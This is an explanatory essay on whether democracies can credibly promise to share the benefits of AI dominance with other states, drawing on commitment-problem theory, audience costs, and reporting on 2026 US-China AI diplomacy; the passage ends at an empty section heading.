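# Whether democracies make more credible promises to share AI dominance

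## What is promised, and why it is hard to believe

The question of whether democracies make more credible promises to share AI dominance arises because AI may give the leading state a large and lasting advantage in wealth, weapons and research. Before it dominates, that state could offer other governments a *sharing promise* in return for accepting its lead, pledging to give them part of the benefits or not to use its advantage against them. The promise is *credible* if they believe it because they expect that the state will still want to keep it, or will be unable to break it, once it dominates.

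Some argue that elections, legislatures and courts make it harder for democracies to break their promises, which would make an American promise more believable than a Chinese one. Sceptics reply that being a democracy adds little credibility, or even reduces it, because governments change and voters may prefer to keep the gains at home. A bleaker view is that no promise from a dominant state is credible, because nobody could punish it for breaking the promise. Credibility also depends heavily on what exactly the leading state has promised.

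### The bargain

Writers on AI governance use the term strategic benefit-sharing for a deal in which the leading state (the United States, in most proposals) offers money, access to its AI models, or restraint in return for other states accepting its lead. For a rival, acceptance might mean halting its most dangerous projects and leaving alone the leader's data centres and model weights, the files that make up a trained system. An ally that makes chips might agree to keep them from competitors. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, that would regulate AI at home, keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and share benefits among its members to compensate for the burden of regulation. A secure lead might also let the leader slow down for safety work.

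A promise to share AI dominance is narrower than benefit-sharing in general. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) use the term for efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to what AI produces, beyond what markets would spread anyway. They worry that benefit-sharing built around American strategy would reinforce American power and do little for poorer countries. They cite discouraging precedents. Countries that supply genetic material for medical research usually fail to get the resulting products in exchange, and poorer countries have gained little from the United Nations' call to explore space for all humankind. Both cases are evidence that general commitments to share easily come to nothing, but neither shows a state breaking a specific bargain with another.

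The leader can promise to pay, to give access, or not to coerce. These promises differ in how much the leader gives up by keeping them and in how easily anyone can see a breach.

A promise of payment is the easiest to check, because the recipients know the sum and the date and notice at once if a transfer doesn't arrive. The cost is just as visible in the paying country, where a legislature has to find the money and taxpayers can see it being spent.

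Access means letting other states use the leader's models, usually over a network and without the weights. Serving one more user costs little compared with building the system. But the leader can partly break its promise. It can supply a model two generations old, slow it down, cap the number of copies that run at once or filter the answers, and a recipient that has never seen the best system will struggle to tell. The leader can also cut off network access overnight. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, an issue brief from a Washington think tank, describes a fear in Europe and elsewhere that the United States would use a "kill switch" on AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement.

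A leading state gives up nothing on the day it promises restraint. It may give up a great deal later, because keeping the promise means not using its own power, and other states see nothing happen while it keeps its word. Breaches can also be hard to see. If the leading state reminds a smaller one that its hospitals run on the leading state's software, it has already used its advantage, and both governments may prefer to keep that conversation private.

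The leading state could go further and give away some control, for instance by giving others unmonitored copies of its best models or a vote on when to deploy them. This is usually called power-sharing because it changes the balance of power between giver and recipient, whereas benefit-sharing leaves that balance roughly the same. The line is blurry (a large enough irrevocable payment is power too), but it matters here because a state cannot easily take back what it has truly handed over. But the more a concession protects the recipient if the leader later changes its mind, the more it reduces the lead that the leader wanted others to accept.

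### The commitment problem

To *renege* is to break a promise after the other side has relied on it. A *commitment problem* exists when a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one side will later have the power and the incentive to renege. The political scientist James Fearon gave the idea its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that because war is destructive, there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. States sometimes fail to reach it partly because they hide their strength and resolve. But even two states that know everything about each other can fail to settle if one is growing stronger, because no authority above them can hold the stronger one to its word later. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced several apparently different causes of war to a large and rapid shift in the distribution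 of power.

An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Two states divide 100 units of value this year and another 100 next year. If they fight now, the follower wins with probability 0.7, the winner takes everything in both years, and each side loses 20 in the fighting. War is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the follower and 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 to the leader. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 130 to 70.

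But the leader can hand over at most 100 this year, so at least 30 of the follower's 130 must come next year. By then the leader's technology has cut the follower's chance of winning a war to 0.05. A war next year would be worth 0.05 × 100 − 20 = −15 to the follower, so the leader could keep all of next year's 100 without provoking one. The follower foresees this and fights now, because fighting is worth 120 and peace at most 100.

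The deal fails because the follower's chance of winning a war falls so quickly. If it fell only to 0.6, a war next year would still be worth 40 to the follower. The leader would have to concede that much to avoid one, so a deal of 90 now and 40 later would hold. "War" in the example can stand for any costly refusal of the deal, such as sabotage or an all-out race to build the technology first.

AI is a hard case because some people expect it to produce a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power for one state to get its way against all others and to keep that position. A later section covers Patell and Guest's analysis of that situation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem on a smaller scale in pandemics, when governments that have agreed to share medical supplies come under great pressure to renege just as the supplies become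 precious.

Two kinds of penalty might lead a government to keep its word. *Domestic audience costs* are the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public threat or promise. *International reputation costs* are the trust and cooperation a state loses from other states when it breaks a commitment. A leader can face either without the other, for example if voters forgive a broken promise but foreign governments don't.

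Most of the theory of audience costs was developed around threats, but a promise to share AI dominance is an *assurance*, a promise to treat another state well or not to harm it. With a threat, a government announces that it will do harm if the other side does something. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat needs an assurance alongside it, since nobody gives way to a threat if the blow will fall regardless. A leader who abandons a threat may look weak at home, whereas one who breaks an assurance has taken something from foreigners, and part of the public may be pleased.

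Assurances are common and easy to give. On 1 December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the American under-secretary of defence for policy, said that "we are not pursuing the strangulation of China" and that the United States was not seeking regime change there (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). In the same discussion he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. He was describing policy in general, not AI, and a listener in Beijing has to ask what would stop a later official from deciding otherwise.

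### A test for whether a promise will hold

The argument so far fits into one line. A leader keeps a promise if

qA + F ≥ G

where G is the gain from reneging, A the domestic penalty, q the chance that somebody at home imposes it, and F the foreign penalty. All are measured by their value to the leader at the moment of temptation. That moment lies in the future, so other governments have to judge today what the four quantities will be after the balance of power has moved. The figures below are invented.

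| Situation | q | A | F | G | qA + F | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before dominance | 0.3 | 30 | 4 | 10 | 13 | Yes |
| After dominance, same domestic penalty | 0.3 | 30 | 1 | 100 | 10 | No |
| After dominance, penalty is loss of a more valuable office | 0.3 | 400 | 1 | 100 | 121 | Yes |
| The same, but elections are less likely to remove the leader | 0.2 | 400 | 1 | 100 | 81 | No |

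Before dominance, the promise narrowly holds. Dominance raises the gain from reneging tenfold, because the leader has far more to keep and can achieve far more through coercion. It also shrinks the foreign penalty, because the leader no longer needs much from anyone abroad. With A still at 30, even certain punishment (q = 1) would not be enough, since the total penalty would be 31 and the gain from reneging would be 100.

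The third row is the best case for the democratic side. If the penalty is loss of office, and office in a dominant state is worth far more than before, then the penalty grows along with the temptation, and 121 is enough. This works only if elections can still remove the leader. With these numbers, q has to stay above roughly 0.25, and a leader has more reason to try to hold on to an office worth 400.

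Three terms used later relate to this line. A depends on the *winning coalition*, the people whose support a leader needs to stay in office. If its members would rather keep the gains than share them, the penalty for reneging is small, no matter how free the elections are. *Legislative constraint* is the power of an elected assembly to approve, fund, amend or block what the executive has promised. An assembly can use this power to stop a president from reneging, but also to refuse him the money to comply. *Executive aggrandizement*, an elected leader's gradual weakening of checks on the executive, usually through legal means, lowers q.

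The standard remedies for a doubtful promise change different quantities. A ratified treaty is supposed to raise the chance or the size of domestic punishment. Early transfers leave less to withhold and so reduce G. Property in escrow, which a third party would hand over to the victims of a breach, adds to F, but only if the third party is beyond the dominant state's reach. Small steps that let each side restart what it has paused limit what the follower loses if the promise fails.

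Nobody can measure these quantities for a state that does not yet exist, and the line treats a government as one calculating person. The line is useful mainly for seeing which quantity a piece of evidence bears on. For example, a survey of angry voters is evidence about A but not about G.

### Who could make the promise

A government can only promise what it controls, and the companies that build the leading AI systems are private. It can pledge tax money and its own restraint, but access to models is harder to promise because in the United States the firms decide much of that themselves. In spring 2026, the American company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from public release so that hackers could not exploit it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. To guarantee foreign states access for decades, Washington would need a law, a contract or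 ownership.

The US government currently has only loose control over its AI companies. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The one-page document covers internal controls, safety teams, outside audits and board committees but creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to an India Narrative analysis carried by the Indian news agency IANS. The analysis concludes that Washington will depend on the companies' own assurances until it can assess advanced systems independently. This is an obstacle even to modest international commitments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster Voice of America for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the United States and China could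 warn each other of serious AI incidents, each would need rules obliging its own companies to report them.

### What governments have offered by December 2026

No government has made the full bargain on AI. The closest American scheme is the American AI Exports Program. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented its details at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. According to the Atlantic Council, the program connects partner countries' leading AI firms to the American "stack" of chips, software and models, offers financing through bodies such as the World Bank and the Export-Import Bank, and creates a technology corps within the Peace Corps to help buyers use AI in public services.

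These measures are sales, with help for the buyer, and the seller delivers because it wants the next order. None of them commits the United States to give anything away once it dominates, or to refrain from using its position. They could even make buyers more vulnerable, since a country that runs its public services on American systems has more to lose from the kill switch.

President Trump's own words point away from sharing. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he said that the technology was bringing prosperity to people around the globe, and he rejected any "globalist regulation" of it, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That is a claim about what markets will do, with no pledge attached. Towards China he is plainer: VOA reports that he does not want the United States to share its technological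 lead. (Xi Jinping has offered developing countries help with AI, an offer that a later section examines.)

Washington and Beijing do have a dialogue on AI, which Trump and Xi agreed to start in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and the talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry says the first AI dialogue took place that month as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two sides agreed on a channel for AI incidents and another round of dialogue in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

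*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying on 10 November that he expected the US and Chinese governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

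Whether the November round took place is unconfirmed. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the talks as due that month. No report of the meeting or of a cancellation had come to light by 3 December.

The dialogue is about warnings and risks. The closest thing to a promise of restraint is a separate understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that both agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The limit would apply equally to both countries and would leave the stronger one free to use its advantage, as long as a person gave the order. VOA's *US, China leaders agree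 on human control of military SI* found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

China has not accepted an American lead either. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, meanwhile personally guaranteed Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

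## The case that democracies keep such promises better

Trump's guarantee to Xi covers only the years in which both men hold office. The case for trusting democracies more is that elections, opposition parties, legislatures and courts can make a government keep a promise even after the leader who made it has lost interest or left office. Political scientists developed this case in work on threats, alliances, peace between democracies and public debt. They were not writing about AI, so each argument needs adapting before it applies to a promise to share AI dominance.

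Newer arguments hold that the openness of democracies makes them more believable, whereas an older view held that it makes them less so. In *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001), the political scientist Kenneth Schultz quotes Quincy Wright's judgment that democracies are "ill-adapted" to using threats in foreign policy. Wright reasoned that critics at home can cast doubt on a democratic government's will to act, while an autocrat can hide or suppress such doubts.

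### The price of backing down

The first of these arguments rests on domestic audience costs, the political penalty leaders face at home for backing down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The penalty grows the longer the public confrontation lasts, so leaders who would never fight have reason to back down early. A leader who stays in as the penalty grows gives the other side good reason to think that he is willing to fight.

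Fearon expected democracies to build up these costs faster, because voters can easily punish a leader by voting for somebody else, while removing a dictator may take a coup. In the inequality, elections raise q, the chance that somebody at home imposes the penalty, and losing office makes A large.

It is less obvious that voters would want to impose this penalty. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform*, points out that bluffing sometimes works and questions why voters would sack a leader for trying it. Fearon assumes that voters care about national honour. In a model by Alastair Smith, voters treat an abandoned commitment as a sign of incompetence, though Schultz finds it unclear why they should think worse of a leader who backs down than of one who never made the threat.

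It is harder to explain why voters would punish a leader for breaking a sharing promise, because the breach may leave them richer. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2015) takes an answer from Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith. Even voters who gain from a breach can benefit again by removing the leader responsible, because they keep what they gained and foreign governments may trust the successor.

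This is a good reason to expect a large A even after a profitable betrayal, but only while voters want something that foreign trust can bring. Once the state dominates, a successor's clean reputation matters little to voters, so when F falls, A falls too. Voters' concern for national honour doesn't depend on needing foreign trust, and a later section covers experiments that give some idea of how much honour matters to them.

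Leaders who expect punishment also have a reason to promise less. Chiba and colleagues argue that democratic leaders therefore write commitments that they will probably be able to keep. They may agree to consult an ally in a crisis without agreeing to fight, or agree to fight only under narrow conditions. In the Southeast Asian defence treaty (SEATO), for example, the United States limited its duty to fight to "communist aggression", so it had no obligation to help Pakistan in a war against India.

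If that is right, a democracy's good record partly reflects its choice of easy promises, so it is weaker evidence of how the democracy would treat a hard one. By the same reasoning, a clear and unconditional promise is stronger evidence when it comes from a leader who expects to be punished for breaking it. But a careful leader needs some idea of how tempting it will be to break the promise, and a government that pledged to share AI dominance would have to guess this years ahead.

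### An opposition that could have objected

Schultz's contribution was to bring in a second domestic voice, the opposition party. His crisis model is easiest to follow in the simple version from 1999, which leaves the opposition out:

1. A challenger decides whether to demand something from another state under threat of force.
2. The target gives it up or resists.
3. If the target resists, the challenger either fights or backs down and pays an audience cost.

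Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that the disputed prize is worth 100, and that war is worth −20 to the challenger and −100 to the target. If backing down is worth −30 to the challenger, it would rather fight, so its threat is genuine. If backing down is worth −10, it would rather back down, so its threat is a bluff. A target that could tell the difference would yield to every genuine threat and resist every bluff. Challengers would then have no reason to bluff, and there would be no war.

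War can result when the target doesn't know whether a threat is genuine. Suppose it puts the chance at 0.4. Yielding is worth 0 to it, while resisting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so it resists. Four times in ten, the result is a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

In Schultz (1998), *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises*, a government threatens a rival state, an opposition party publicly supports or opposes the threat, and the rival state considers both statements. Both parties want votes. When the opposition expects the threat to succeed, it supports the government so that the government doesn't get all the credit. When it expects failure or an unpopular war, it objects and hopes to benefit later. It has little reason to support a bluff, because a failed bluff damages the government.

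Suppose the opposition endorses 90% of genuine threats and 20% of bluffs. After an endorsement, the target should raise its estimate from 0.4 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. Resisting is now worth −50, so the target yields. After an objection, the estimate falls to about 0.08, and the target can resist at little risk. Schultz calls these the confirmatory and restraining effects of opposition. A ruler who forces everyone to applaud gets neither effect, because applause follows genuine threats and bluffs alike. Kristopher Ramsay's *Politics at the Water's Edge* reached a similar conclusion with a later model, in which the opposition's message is credible because electoral competition is public.

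Schultz's evidence on threats is fairly strong. Other states should doubt democratic threats and resist them more often if democracy matters mainly by making war costly for leaders, but resist them less often if it matters mainly by making threats more honest. In Schultz's data on militarized disputes from 1816 to 1980, targets responded with force less often when the challenger was a democracy, and the difference was as large as the one between a minor and a major power. In the book, which draws on roughly 1,800 crises, Schultz puts the reduction at about 30%. He also examined 56 attempts to deter an attack on a protégé and found that democratic defenders generally did better, especially when all the major opposition parties supported them.

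These are correlations, and they may arise because democracies target states that are unlikely to fight back. Schultz tested for this in the 1999 article but ruled it out only tentatively.

A threat depends on what the present government is willing to do this month, which the opposition is well placed to judge. With a promise to share AI dominance, the government makes its pledge, the opposition endorses it or objects, and other states accept the country's lead or refuse it, all years before some government decides whether to deliver. Nobody in either party knows yet how tempting it will be to renege after dominance. An endorsement can show that the party likely to govern next has publicly backed the deal and doesn't expect to win votes by attacking it.

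The opposition also has less reason to expose a false sharing promise than a bluff. When another state calls a bluff, the government looks foolish and the opposition benefits. But both parties can gain if foreigners believe a false sharing promise, because it persuades rivals to accept the country's lead and breaking it later may let the country keep a fortune. The table applies the same arithmetic to three cases, each starting from a belief of 0.4.

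| What the opposition endorses | Share of genuine commitments endorsed | Share of false ones endorsed | Belief after endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat, with a free opposition | 90% | 20% | 0.75 |
| A threat, with compulsory support | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| A sharing promise that would pay to break | 90% | 80% | 0.43 |

The last row is a pessimistic guess. An opposition that votes for a new tax to fund the first transfers loses some support among its own voters, and it is unlikely to accept that for a promise it thinks is empty. Other governments should therefore give far more weight to support that loses a party votes than to a bipartisan resolution.

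An endorsement mostly changes what other states believe about the terms of the inequality. Later, an active opposition can raise q itself by publicizing a breach. Matthew Baum and Philip Potter argue in *War and Democratic Constraint* (2015) that this requires both a robust opposition and media that carry its criticism to citizens, and that democracies differ in both. If the leading state quietly gave foreign users a slower model, an opposition politician would have to find out and then persuade voters to care.

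### Open politics, constitutions and orderly succession

In *Reliable Partners*, Charles Lipson (2003) explains peace between constitutional democracies by their "contracting advantage", or ability to make durable agreements with each other. He argues that they have this advantage because each can observe the other's politics, and because constitutional rules, independent officials and the political damage from abandoning a public commitment constrain their leaders. Openness also weakens a democracy's bargaining position, since outsiders who watch its debates learn how much it would concede. Lipson accepts this drawback because the same openness makes a democracy's promises more credible.

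Constitutions and independent officials raise q. A court that can order the government to honour a statute, or a civil servant who refuses an unlawful instruction, can impose a penalty without waiting for an election. But judges and officials need a law to enforce, and a president's spoken assurance doesn't give them one.

Lipson also devotes a chapter to leadership succession, a cause of war on which democracies have a structural advantage. When power passes by a known procedure, other states know when the leadership may change and who is likely to take over, and the new government normally inherits the old one's treaties. When an autocrat dies, other states can face a successor nobody predicted. Orderly succession makes the future values of A and G easier to estimate, provided the candidates have roughly similar foreign policy goals, but it does not increase the penalty for reneging.

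Lipson also argues that a democracy's open debate before it breaks an agreement gives its partner advance notice and a chance to protect itself. The warning doesn't change the leader's incentive to break the agreement, but it reduces what the follower stands to lose. How much it helps depends on the timing. In the earlier example of two states dividing 200 units, a follower that still had a 0.6 chance of winning a war could use a warning to insist on better terms, but could do little with it once that chance had fallen to 0.05. Advance notice is therefore more useful when the bargain is made in small steps and the follower can stop at each one, or when the recipient could still build or buy another system.

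Lipson's claim also covers only bargains in which both parties are constitutional democracies. Japan or Germany could invoke it when dealing with the United States. China could watch Congress debate just as Japan can, but China would have to make promises too, and the United States could not observe Chinese politics in the same way. An American president who doubted that China was keeping its promises would have an excuse, or a good reason, to break his own.

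### Legislatures as a source of credibility

An executive who negotiates alone can sign an agreement quickly but may lack the votes to carry it out. Lisa Martin, in *Democratic Commitments* (2000), argues that legislatures give international commitments credibility, partly because their open proceedings bring out objections before an agreement takes effect. Involving legislators slows negotiations, but any agreement reached already has the support of the people who must pass the laws and approve the funding, so the state is more likely to implement it.

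Martin's American cases include economic sanctions, food aid and the choice between treaties and executive agreements, which a president can conclude without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Alm and Burkhart, reviewing the book, report that she finds legislatures influence international cooperation far more than is commonly estimated, in parliamentary as well as presidential systems. In parliamentary Denmark, for example, ministers clear their negotiating position with a parliamentary committee before important decisions in Brussels, so their counterparts know that a majority at home already supports what they agree to.

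Legislative constraint can raise both q and A for a sharing promise. If Congress had written the transfers into law, a president who wanted to stop them would have to either openly break the law or persuade Congress to repeal it, and either course would give his opponents a clear occasion to resist. A law could also bind the private AI companies.

The mechanism works best for payments, since legislatures control public money. It can work for access if the law sets a standard that outsiders can check, such as getting the same model on the same day as domestic customers. It works least well for restraint, because a statute can't easily stop an official from making a threat in private.

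This argument depends on the assembly wanting the promise kept. In Schultz's model, the opposition can speak but has no direct power to stop a war. Shea, Teo and Levy (2014) drop that restriction in *Opposition Politics and International Crises*. Their opposition controls some political resources and uses them for partisan ends, a pattern they examine in the Quasi-War of 1798 between the United States and France. Applied to AI, their model implies that an opposition party would defend or obstruct a sharing promise depending on which helped it more at the time.

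### Creditors with seats in parliament

The best-known historical argument that representative government makes promises believable is about public debt. A king who borrows for a war faces a commitment problem. Once he has spent the money, he has a strong incentive to default, and his lenders cannot take him to court, so they charge high interest or refuse to lend.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that after the Revolution of 1688, England largely solved the problem of making its government's promises credible. The Stuart kings had forced their subjects to lend to them and delayed repayment, and Charles II suspended payments on much of his debt in 1672. After 1688 the Crown could not raise taxes without Parliament, where the people who lent to the state had strong representation. A king who defaulted would have put his own revenue at risk.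 Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, because people were now willing to lend.

Schultz and Weingast (2003), in *The Democratic Advantage*, extended the argument to long rivalries between states. They argue that where lenders can punish a leader who defaults, the state gets more credit at lower interest. It can then borrow in an emergency instead of raising taxes so high that they badly damage its economy, and over decades this helps it outlast its rival. This is an encouraging precedent for other governments, since the state that limited its own freedom to default became more powerful by doing so.

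In the inequality, the creditors' political power raises A because they belong to the winning coalition, and a leader who cheats them loses supporters he needs. The people a sharing promise is meant to benefit are outside that coalition. A government in Nairobi or Beijing has no votes in Congress, and neither do its citizens. The English constitution protected lenders because they were represented in Parliament, so we can infer little from their case about how it would have treated foreigners with no influence there.

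Evidence from poorer democracies suggests that the location of creditors matters a lot. Nikhil Kalyanpur, on his blog *The Price of Power*, describes work by Sebastian Saiegh, who compared debt rescheduling and interest rates across countries. Democracies in the developing world were more likely than autocracies to reschedule their debts, and their interest rates did not differ systematically once Saiegh allowed for risk. Kalyanpur traces the problem to the assumption that creditors are domestic. When foreigners hold much of the debt, voters may well prefer a default to higher taxes.

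A leading state could try to recreate the English arrangement by giving people at home a stake in the foreigners' claim. It might pay its transfers in the same kind of bonds that its own pension funds hold, so that it could not easily default on foreigners alone. Access has more natural supporters at home, since American firms that sell AI abroad would lose customers if Washington cut off foreign access. Those firms would have a reason to lobby against a cutoff as long as foreign sales mattered to them, though they would not object if the government raised the price.

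### Institutions that bind the strong

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) studies the situation closest to the AI bargain. He asked what a state does when it wins a major war and is far stronger than every other state. It can dominate the others, abandon them, or build an order that they accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so the winner offers *strategic restraint*, limiting how it will use its power if they join an order that suits it. Ikenberry compared the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 with the period after the Cold War.

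Institutions make the restraint believable by tying the strong state to the weak ones in ways that are hard to undo. After 1945 the United States joined a permanent alliance, put troops in Europe under an integrated command and worked through bodies with agreed procedures. Governments, armies and companies come to rely on such bodies, so leaving gets harder each year.

Ikenberry thinks that democracies keep such promises better for two reasons. Allies can see how an open government reaches its decisions, so its policies seldom surprise them. They can also influence those decisions, because power in a democracy is spread across many offices. An allied government that fails to persuade the president can try a senator, a department or a newspaper. This gives foreigners without a vote some of the influence that English creditors had in Parliament, although senators who listen to an ambassador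 still need their own constituents' votes.

In this theory, institutions can affect both sides of the inequality. F rises if the leader would lose bases, markets or cooperation it still uses by leaving the institutions. G falls if the institutions have already moved something valuable out of the leader's sole control. In AI, the leader might build part of its computing capacity on allied territory, or let allied engineers run shared systems that its own services depend on. These arrangements bind the leader only while it can't cheaply replace them at home.

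They also need a leader with a reason to accept them. In Ikenberry's account, a victorious state limits itself partly as an investment, because it expects its advantage to shrink and wants rules that will still protect its interests when it is weaker. In 1945 the United States could foresee that Europe and Japan would recover, and it soon wanted allies against the Soviet Union. A state that expected AI to keep it ahead permanently would have much less reason to make that investment.

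## The case that democracy adds little credibility or reduces it

If elections, opposition parties and legislatures make a state's word more reliable, democracies should stand by their allies and succeed with their threats more often than other states do. Their voters should also sometimes remove leaders who don't do what they said they would. Political scientists who looked for these effects in the 2000s and early 2010s mostly found less than they expected from the theory. Almost all of them studied threats or military alliances, so the case also depends on how far their findings apply to a promise to share AI dominance.

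### Why an unreliable state might sign more treaties

Democracies have more durable alliances than other states, but *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Gartzke and Gleditsch 2004) offers an explanation other than good faith. A treaty makes a promise more credible but takes effort to negotiate and ratify, so a state signs one only when the added credibility justifies the effort. The states that gain most are those whose promises are least credible without a treaty, and the paper argues that democracies are "most improved" by formal commitments.

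On this view, a democracy's informal promises are weak partly because most voters don't have time to follow foreign policy, which gives organised interests an outsized say. Governments also change, and each has its own supporters to reward, so a commitment that suited one majority may not suit the next (a later section covers reversals after elections). Both problems would affect a promise to share the benefits of AI. The beneficiaries would live abroad, while the companies and agencies that wanted the same money or computing capacity would have lobbyists in the capital.

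With invented numbers, the argument about treaties runs like this:

1. A democracy keeps 30% of its informal promises, and an autocracy keeps 60%.
2. A treaty would raise those figures to 65% and 70%.
3. A treaty is worth the trouble only if it adds at least 20 points.
4. The democracy would gain 35 points, so it signs. The autocracy would gain only 10, so it doesn't.
5. A researcher who counts treaties concludes that the democracy is the more committed of the two, although the autocracy was more likely to keep its word either way.

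The same reasoning applies to how long treaties last, since a democracy has more to lose by letting one lapse. Gartzke and Gleditsch therefore measured whether allies joined the fighting when their partners were at war, rather than the number or duration of alliances. On that measure, democracies were less reliable allies.

Counting how often allies intervene is a better test than counting treaties, but an ally that stays out of a war has not always broken a promise. If democratic leaders prefer narrow terms, as Chiba and colleagues argue, democracies will look unreliable by this measure even if they honour their treaties in full. Attackers also tend to avoid countries whose allies they expect to fight, so the wars that do break out disproportionately involve alliances that the attacker already doubted.

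In *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, Gibler and Nieman find that democracies are neither more nor less reliable allies than other regimes once they model how states develop alongside how allies behave. They point out that democracy is partly a product of the same conditions that make conflict less likely, so effects attributed to democracy in a simple comparison may come from those conditions. They also find that alliances formed during conflict are particularly unreliable. If the parallel holds, a sharing promise made during a race to build advanced AI may be unreliable too.

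Allies sometimes act as though a democracy's formal pledge is not enough. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Biden promised to defend "every inch" of NATO territory. Poland still raised its military budget by 60% and asked for American nuclear weapons on its soil, according to *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute. Doubts about the US commitment would explain this, but so would greater fear of Russia.

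### What voters did when leaders backed down

Audience costs depend on voters who mind inconsistency for its own sake. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for a public that had opposed using force but still punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it. They found no clear case, even though they chose crises that the theory should explain easily.

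The clearest ultimatum they found was in the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to pull back from the canal and threatened to intervene in whatever strength was necessary. Egypt refused, and the British and French attacked but stopped within days under American financial pressure. In September, 49% of British respondents had opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34% had supported one. After the ceasefire, 53% approved of Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the situation. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. His critics attacked him for using force at all and for lying to Parliament about collusion with Israel, but few complained that he had failed to carry out his threat.

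The crisis began after two democracies, the United States and Britain, broke a promise to help finance Egypt's Aswan Dam. They reneged after Egypt received large Soviet arms deliveries, and President Nasser responded by nationalising the canal. Snyder and Borghard examine how voters reacted to the ultimatum, not to the withdrawn money, so it remains open whether anyone in London or Washington suffered consequences for breaking the promise.

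President Carter suffered politically during the Iran hostage crisis, when he threatened military action in April 1980 and then attempted only a rescue, which failed. But public opinion had already hardened by January, when 58% of Americans wanted stronger action. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that Carter had done less than he threatened, though they concede that no pollster asked exactly that.

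They also argue that leaders rarely commit themselves clearly enough for anyone to show that they broke their word. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that created a new commitment for the state making it. Leaders preferred phrases such as "grave consequences", which leave room for retreat. When Kennedy's advisers discussed his warning about Soviet missiles in Cuba, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, observed that the administration had said only that it would act, not how.

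Foreign leaders, for their part, seldom seem to have worked through the domestic politics as the theory requires. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba without consulting any specialists on the United States. Mao may have taken criticism in the Indian press for the Indian government's own policy. Nasser did pay attention to British politics, but what he noticed was a mass rally against the war in Trafalgar Square, which made the threat less believable. That fits Schultz's account of opposition parties much better than Fearon's account of audience costs. (A later section describes a 2026 experiment on whether people perceive such differences between regimes.)

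The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), which covers crises including Fashoda in 1898, Agadir in 1911 and Cuba. As the political scientist Branislav Slantchev summarizes it, Trachtenberg claims that democratic leaders could tie their own hands but prefer not to, that opponents ignore them when they do, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev replies that audience-cost theory does not specify which regimes can generate the costs. This reply may save the theory, but it removes the theory's reason for expecting a democracy's promises to be more credible.

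If voters judge a policy by its substance, the term A in the inequality depends on what they want when the promise comes due. A promise of restraint might then be more credible than a promise of payment, because voters often dislike military interventions abroad even when nobody has promised to avoid them. But President Clinton intervened in Haiti in 1994 even though only 31% of Americans supported it.

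### Penalties too strong to observe

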